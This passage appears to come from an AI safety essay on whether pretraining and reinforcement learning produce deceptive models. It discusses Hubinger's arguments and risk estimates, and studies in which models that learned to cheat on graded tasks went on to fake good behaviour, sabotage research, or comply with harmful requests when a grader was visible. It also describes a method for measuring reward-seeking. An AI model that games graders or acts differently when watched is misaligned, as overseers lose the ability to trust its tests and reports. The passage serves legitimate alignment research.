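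Pretraining also scores each token immediately and doesn't directly reward caring about anything later. Deception is worthwhile only for a model that cares about what happens after training and knows that it is in training. Gradient descent makes small changes that lower the loss immediately, and neither trait helps with deception on its own. It therefore creates no pressure toward a long-term goal in a model that doesn't know it is in training, or toward learning about training for the sake of deception in a model without such a goal.

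However, a model might also learn about its training because this helps it predict text. Hubinger and colleagues at first said that such awareness matters very little for pretraining. A reader objected that it should matter more as developers clean their data more thoroughly. For example, a model that knows developers remove duplicates could give a lower probability to a passage it has already seen. Hubinger and colleagues replied by pointing to a footnote that lists several such benefits. Knowing how AI systems work also helps a model predict research papers about them, the decisions of AI companies, and text written by other AIs or by the model itself.

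These replies weaken the argument from gradient descent, since awareness can develop simply because it improves predictions, but they don't explain where a long-term goal would come from. Hubinger and colleagues suggest it could come from learning to predict people. People make long-term plans, so a model that predicts them well must be able to represent such planning, and training might later lead the model to use that ability for its own plans.

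They also see a weakness in their argument from simplicity. A predictor has to determine what data it is predicting in situations unlike its training, such as a future in which nobody collects web pages. Specifying this takes extra information, whereas a deceptive model could choose whichever answer served its goal. They suggest collecting data as simply as possible, so that an honest predictor needs less of this information.

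In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recalls his rough estimates of these risks from the start of 2024. He gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment, 10–15% to reinforcement learning accidentally selecting a harmful character, and 20–25% to rewards for long tasks that involve influencing the world. These are one researcher's judgments, but Hubinger takes deception seriously and still considered pretraining the least dangerous of the three.

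### What later reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can weaken every part of the case for predictors. The rewarded goal may be complicated, the model may benefit from understanding how its trainers score it, and one reward may depend on a long series of actions. Prediction rewards keep the goal simple but lengthen the series of actions. In RLP, the model writes up to 2,048 tokens before the prediction that is rewarded, which is still far shorter than a task that takes days. The reward also doesn't depend on any change in the world, unless developers apply this kind of reward to live forecasts.

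After reinforcement learning, a model may still be a predictor that has only learned which character to predict. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain. A model that always has to be helpful no longer needs to represent a helpful person in full, and training could remove everything but the part that pursues results. They suggest mixing in more pretraining, or penalising the model for moving too far from its original predictions, so that it still has to predict other kinds of text.

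Experiments conflict on how far bad habits from reinforcement learning spread. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a base model hints about cheating and trained it in some of the company's real programming environments. As soon as the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious people, fake good behaviour and sabotage research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but did not develop these other behaviours.

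In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a much narrower effect in Hacker Opus, a version of Claude they had deliberately trained on bad tasks. Hacker Opus cheated on graded tasks, including a replica of the one that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. But it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the open internet, as the ordinary model did. It agreed to such requests only when the prompt said its work would be graded and the researchers had placed a grader in plain view.

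One explanation is that the model learned to treat cheating as part of what graded tasks require, so cheating didn't change its general character. This would fit the earlier finding that permission to cheat stopped the damage from spreading, and the insecure-code finding that a model could write the same bad code for a cybersecurity class without becoming malicious in general. The writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that habits which need no deliberation, such as a writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate schemes for reaching a goal don't. The two Anthropic studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

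Hacker Opus is mildly reassuring about the values that models take from text, because heavy training on bad rewards left those values mostly intact in ordinary conversations. But the model abandoned them when it saw a grader, which is serious because many real tasks also come with scores and targets, where a model could do the same. If a model behaves differently when it expects a grade, a safety test that looks like a test may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

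Højmark and colleagues propose a way to examine this directly. They train models on documents that plant contrasting beliefs, then use differences in behaviour to measure how strongly a model seeks reward. This method could also test models trained with prediction rewards. Researchers could train one copy of a forecasting model on documents saying that its scorer gives higher scores to confident forecasts, and another on documents saying that it gives higher scores to cautious ones. If the first copy then became more confident about the same events and the second more cautious, both would be aiming for a high score rather than an accurate forecast.
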